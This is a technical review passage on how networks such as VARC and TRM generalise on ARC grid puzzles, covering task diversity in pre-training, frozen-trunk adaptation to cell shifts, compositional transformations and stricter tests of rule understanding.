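Hu and colleagues measured the effect of task diversity by pre-training VARC on 0, 16, 80 or 400 tasks. It scored 26.4%, 43.1%, 49.6% and 54.5%, respectively, on the evaluation tasks. The first 16 tasks, 4% of the full set, produced 59% of the total gain. The next two fivefold increases added 6.5 and 4.9 points.

Sixteen rules can hardly cover the rules of 400 evaluation tasks, so most of what VARC gained from the sixteen must be general. This agrees with McGovern's suspicion that ARC tasks mainly share basics such as grid sizes and colours.

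Combining these runs with those that varied the number of RE-ARC pairs per task helps to separate the number of rules from the amount of practice on each. The table is sorted by the number of distinct training pairs, and assumes that the runs with fewer tasks also had 1,000 generated pairs for each task:

| Training tasks | RE-ARC pairs per task | Distinct pairs, about | Pass@2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
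| 0 | – | 0 | 26.4 |
| 400 | 0 | 1,300 | 31.5 |
| 400 | 10 | 5,300 | 38.6 |
| 16 | 1,000 | 16,000 | 43.1 |
| 400 | 100 | 41,300 | 52.3 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 80,000 | 49.6 |
| 400 | 1,000 | 401,300 | 54.0 and 54.5 |

Training on 16 rules with many pairs each prepared VARC much better than training on 400 rules with about three pairs each. Task diversity still matters, because 400 tasks with 100 extra pairs each did better than 80 tasks with 1,000 each, despite supplying half as many extra pairs in total. That gap is 2.7 points, and the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1 point.

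More pairs also mean longer training if the number of passes through the data stays the same, so part of the gain could come from extra optimiser steps. This part is probably small, because repeating a small set of pairs did not make up for the lack of new ones. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck trained VARC for 40 million presentations on the 1,302 original pairs and their variants, and it scored only 28.75% to 34.88% at its usual test-time budget.

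Training on RE-ARC pairs may also expose a network to a wider family of rules than the 400 original tasks contain. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) point out in *PotARCin* that some RE-ARC generators broaden the original rule. In one ARC task, every grid is 3 by 3 with one grey cell per row, and the position of the grey cell determines the colour of the whole row. The RE-ARC generator produces grids of other widths, divides each row into three regions and chooses the colour according to which region contains the grey cell. This broader rule is consistent with the demonstration pairs, but a solver would have little reason to infer it from them.

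TRM showed no clear benefit from RE-ARC, but that test differed from VARC's. Trelis used only three variants of each RE-ARC task, compared with 1,000 for each of the other tasks, and scored the network on tasks whose demonstration pairs were already in the training data. General preparation is less useful to a network that has already trained on a task's own pairs, so the result is only weak evidence about adaptation to unseen tasks.

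### Fewer, harder tasks

Most ARC-AGI-2 training tasks are much easier than the hidden ones, so McGovern asked whether TRM would adapt better after long training on a small set of hard tasks. To find hard tasks, McGovern had the language model GPT-5-mini try about eight times to write a program for each training task, and discarded every task it solved. McGovern chose 120 of the remaining 137 and added 110 public evaluation tasks.

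A third set extended the standard one slightly. It added 50 puzzles from a human-reviewed collection called tama and the test pairs of 100 evaluation tasks, and withheld ten evaluation tasks. All three networks then adapted to the hidden tasks in the competition:

| | Standard | Expanded | Hard only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training tasks | 1,280 | 1,320 | 230 |
| Epochs | 100,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
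| Presentations, roughly | 560 million | 1.2 billion | 1.0 billion |
| Batch size | 768 | 1,536 | 1,536 |
| Adaptation steps | 12,500 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Semi-private score (%) | 6.67 | 4.25 | 1.27 |

The gap between the standard and expanded sets is within noise, because resubmissions of the standard network alone ranged from 3.33% to 6.67%. The network trained on the hard set scored 5.4 points below the best of those submissions (about 2.2 standard errors), but only 2.1 points below the worst (about one standard error). This is some evidence that the hard set was worse, but there is no evidence that more data or longer training helped.

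McGovern suggests that the easier tasks or the ConceptARC tasks bring useful diversity or relevant concepts, but accepts that the drop could be noise. The suggestion is plausible, but the hard set differed from the standard one in diversity, difficulty and duration at once. Each pair also received ten times as many presentations, which could have made overfitting worse, and the batch size and learning rate had doubled.

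The expanded and hard sets make a fairer comparison because both runs used the same batch size and number of adaptation steps, and a similar amount of training. Their results differ by 3.0 points, or 1.4 standard errors, so the comparison is inconclusive. Training on 230 tasks drawn at random from the standard set, for as many epochs as on the hard set, would separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of having fewer tasks. But detecting a difference of a few points would require a test set much larger than 120 tasks.

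### Which new shifts a frozen trunk can produce

In ARC, it is hard to tell how far a new rule is from the training rules, so Deliège and colleagues built a dataset in which this distance is known. Each task shows a single coloured cell on a 10-by-10 grid, and the rule shifts it by up to five cells left or right and up to five cells up or down, giving 11 × 11 = 121 rules. They arrange these rules in a square, with horizontal shifts along one side and vertical shifts along the other.

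They trained VARC networks on some of these rules and tested them on the rest. At test time they updated only the task embedding, so the frozen trunk had to carry out every new shift using what it had learned in training.

New shifts between the training shifts usually worked, and shifts outside the trained range failed. The best predictor of success was how many training shifts lay in the same row and in the same column as the new one. Once there were at least two in each, the success rate rose sharply. In the smaller invented example below, T is a training shift, s is a new shift that should work according to this finding, and a dot is one that should fail:

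```
                     horizontal shift
                 -3  -2  -1   0   1   2   3

vertical    3     .   .   .   .   .   .   .
shift       2     .   T   T   T   T   T   .
            1     .   T   s   s   s   T   .
            0     .   T   s   s   s   T   .
           -1     .   T   s   s   s   T   .
           -2     .   T   T   T   T   T   .
           -3     .   .   .   .   .   .   .
```

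Adaptation works for the shift (1, 1) because the training tasks included "one right" with two vertical shifts and "one up" with two horizontal shifts. No training task had a horizontal shift of 3, so adaptation fails for every shift in that column.

With 33 training shifts, three in every row and column, the network solved nearly all of the other 88. The exception was the rule that leaves the cell in place, possibly because every training task involved some movement. With 30 shifts chosen at random, the network did worse on rows and columns that contained only one training shift, so the choice of training rules can matter as much as their number.

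Another network trained on every purely horizontal and every purely vertical shift but on no diagonal ones. Although this training covered all the components of the diagonal shifts, the network could not combine them. This failure is consistent with the finding about rows and columns, because each diagonal shift had only one training shift in its row and one in its column. Deliège and colleagues suggest that a network gains little from representing "two right" as a separate component if it occurs in only one task, but that when it occurs with several vertical shifts, reusing one representation is the easier way to fit them all.

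The embeddings also suggest why the network cannot go beyond the trained range. The embedding for "three right, two up" is close to those for "three right" and "two up" but much farther from those for "one right" and "one up". The network seems to store "three right" as a single item instead of as three one-cell steps. Deliège and colleagues searched by hand and by optimisation for an embedding that would combine "three right" and "one right" into "four right", but found none. Applying two embeddings in sequence did not work either.

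Learning to combine one kind of component did not transfer to another. One network had trained on 49 shifts, most of them diagonal, so it had already learned to combine horizontal with vertical movement. With its trunk frozen, it still failed every combination of a shift with a colour change.

### What full fine-tuning changes

When Deliège and colleagues also trained the trunk, VARC solved all the shift tasks and nearly all the tasks that combined a shift with a colour change. The limits above therefore come from freezing the trunk rather than from test-time training in general.

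These scores also show generalisation within a task. If the cell has to stay on the grid, the shift "three right, two down" can start from 7 × 8 = 56 positions, and ten demonstration pairs cover at most ten of them. The adapted network also has to move the cell correctly from positions that are not in the demonstrations.

These results are much weaker evidence that pre-training on some shifts helps with others. Deliège and colleagues do not report how a network with random weights performs on the same tasks, and ten example pairs might be enough for it to learn such a simple rule. If it also scored 100%, the pre-trained network's success would not be evidence of transfer. It would be more informative to compare how many optimiser steps the two networks need, especially for shifts both inside and outside the trained range. If pre-training reduced the number of steps as much outside the range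 as inside it, the reduction would come from general skills rather than from having learned nearby rules.

The rules of ARC tasks are also harder to infer, because each task provides about three example pairs instead of ten and its rule usually depends on what is in the grid. When the task is a shift by a fixed amount, a rule that fits the pairs is unlikely to give wrong answers on other inputs.

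### Simple rules that ARC training leaves out

A network pre-trained on ARC puzzles need not have learned the simplest grid operations. Deliège and colleagues took the VARC network of Hu and colleagues and updated only its embedding on two sets of simple rules:

| Test rules | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 121 shifts of a single cell | 11.6 | 19.8 |
| 15 rules made of up to two steps: one left, one up, grow in four directions, grow in all directions | 56 | 67.3 |

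The shifts look far easier to people than most ARC puzzles, but the network did about as well on them as on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, where the same method reached 17.2%. A possible reason is that the network had little practice moving objects a fixed distance, because ARC rules often move them to a landmark such as an edge or another object, as in the gravity puzzle.

Deliège and colleagues conclude that VARC mainly "interpolates" between the operations in its training tasks. That fits both experiments when the trunk is frozen, but after full fine-tuning VARC solved the simple rules too. Their conclusion also suggests that some of the evaluation tasks VARC solves are close to tasks it trained on. They found that one of them, in ARC-AGI-1, duplicates a training task under another name.

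VARC's results on ConceptARC show that even full fine-tuning often captures only part of a rule. VARC got 53.8% of the individual test inputs right, or about 258 of 480, but it solved all three inputs for only 52 of the 160 tasks. On the other 108 tasks, it got about 102 inputs right, which averages to about one per task.

The successes were concentrated in certain tasks, though. If every input had the same 53.8% chance, VARC would have solved all three for about 16% of tasks instead of 32.5%. It solved some tasks reliably, but on many others it solved only some of the inputs. These partial successes could come from a narrower rule that fits the demonstration pairs, like "move every coloured cell to the bottom row" in the gravity puzzle, or from an occasional wrong cell. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish these causes.

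### Combining three transformations

*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether adapting a model on simple rules prepares it to combine them. In one puzzle, objects of a certain shape turn clockwise, objects of a certain colour move one cell to the right, and objects next to a marker grow to the left. Six worked examples show one transformation at a time and six show two. The model must then transform an object to which all three apply.

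Franzen and colleagues, whose team won the 2024 ARC Prize, had fine-tuned the two language models used in the experiment on ARC-like puzzles. Before test-time training, the 3-billion-parameter model solved 0.87% of the new combinations of transformations, and the 8-billion-parameter model solved 0.70%. Afterwards, they solved 73.70% and 78.20%, respectively. None of the examples in the adaptation data combined three transformations.

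Although the gain is large, the models may already have known the transformations. Before adaptation, the larger model solved 95.71% of the tasks when the worked examples showed the same three-part combination as the test. In the harder version, 82% of its errors came from applying only one or two of the three transformations. Every pair in an ordinary ARC task follows the same rule, so a model used to ARC may not have learned to combine rules from different examples. Adaptation probably taught the models, in part, how these puzzles work. After adaptation, omitting one transformation was still the most common error, accounting for 72% of the model's mistakes.

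The models may also have had far more than 12 examples to learn from. Mondorf and colleagues describe the adaptation as one pass over the examples of the test set, repeated 48 times with different variants. The test set has 8,546 puzzles with 12 examples each, or about 102,600 examples in total. If a single adapter trained on all of them, as this description suggests, the result is evidence for joint adaptation to a large family of related puzzles, but it does not show that 12 examples are enough.

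Mondorf and colleagues also trained a 5.7-million-parameter transformer from scratch on 82,908 such puzzles, each with its own assignment of transformations to shapes, colours and markers. This network takes the examples as part of its input, so it needs no optimiser steps at test time. It solved 78.26% of the same test puzzles and averaged 86.73% across four different splits of the data.

The network had trained on eight of the ten possible sets of three transformation types and was tested on the other two, so every pair of types had appeared together during training. Like the shifts that VARC solved with a frozen trunk, the two test combinations were new but closely resembled several different training tasks.

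The worked examples mattered in a similar way. When Mondorf and colleagues removed the examples that combined two transformations, average accuracy fell from 86.73% to 21.01%, though results varied widely between data splits. Removing the examples of single transformations lowered it only to 75.27%. The network was much better at combining three transformations when it had seen pairs than when it had seen only single transformations.

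Mondorf and colleagues trained another small transformer more narrowly, on 1,260 grid pairs in which each shape, colour or marker always meant the same transformation. It fitted more than 99% of its training data but solved none of 20 new combinations. They conclude that a network has to train on changing rules before it can combine them. The comparison is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the network trained on changing rules also had about 66 times as many puzzles, each with ten test inputs. Also, a network that solves 10% of new combinations would have a 12% chance of failing all 20 tests.

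### Harder puzzles and stricter tests

Among real puzzles, ARC-AGI-2 comes closest to testing whether adaptation works on tasks less like the training tasks. Hu and colleagues pre-trained VARC only on ARC-AGI-1 data and adapted it to each ARC-AGI-2 evaluation task. It scored 8.3%, compared with 54.5% on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. The published TRM scored 7.8%, although its training data included 1,000 ARC-AGI-2 training tasks and the demonstration pairs of the test tasks.

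So training on 400 easier puzzles prepared VARC about as well as training on more relevant data prepared TRM, a different network. But VARC's 8.3% is only about ten tasks, and if it had trained on any of the six tasks that also appear in ARC-AGI-1, its score on new rules would be lower.

Ingram and Merritt's small transformer got 2.34% of whole grids right on RE-ARC and 0.34% on ARC-AGI-2. They attribute its failures mainly to a "Compositional Gap". After fine-tuning on individual RE-ARC tasks, the network got more than 80% of cells right but fewer than 10% of whole grids on 210 of 302 tasks.

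A network can show such a gap without having any special difficulty combining parts. If it gets each cell of a 10-by-10 grid right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole grid right only 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006). The shift experiments are better evidence about how well a network combines parts, because they control which components it has trained on.

A model can also produce a correct grid without learning the rule well enough to use it in other ways. Beger and colleagues tested five language models on such uses, including writing the rule as a program, repairing a wrong example and working back from an output to an input. On the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, the models passed all five tests 25 to 52 percentage points less often than they produced the correct grid. On 50 newly written puzzles, they passed all five only 1% to 8% of the time.

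Those models date from early 2026 and mostly ran with low reasoning effort, so the numbers do not measure today's best systems. The scores also drop partly because a model has to pass five tests instead of one. Beger and colleagues ran a more informative check on 20 tasks where GPT-5.4 had passed every test. They gave it ten new sets of tests for each task, and it failed at least one set on 15 of the 20 tasks.

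VARC and TRM produce only output grids, so most of these tests do not apply to them, but both can be tested on fresh inputs. The 50 new puzzles come with programs that generate further examples, so an experimenter could adapt VARC to a few pairs from each puzzle and then test it on 50 new inputs instead of one or two. A network that had learned the whole rule would get nearly all of them right, while one that had learned a narrower rule would fail on a recognisable group of inputs, such as grids in which two cells fall down the same column.
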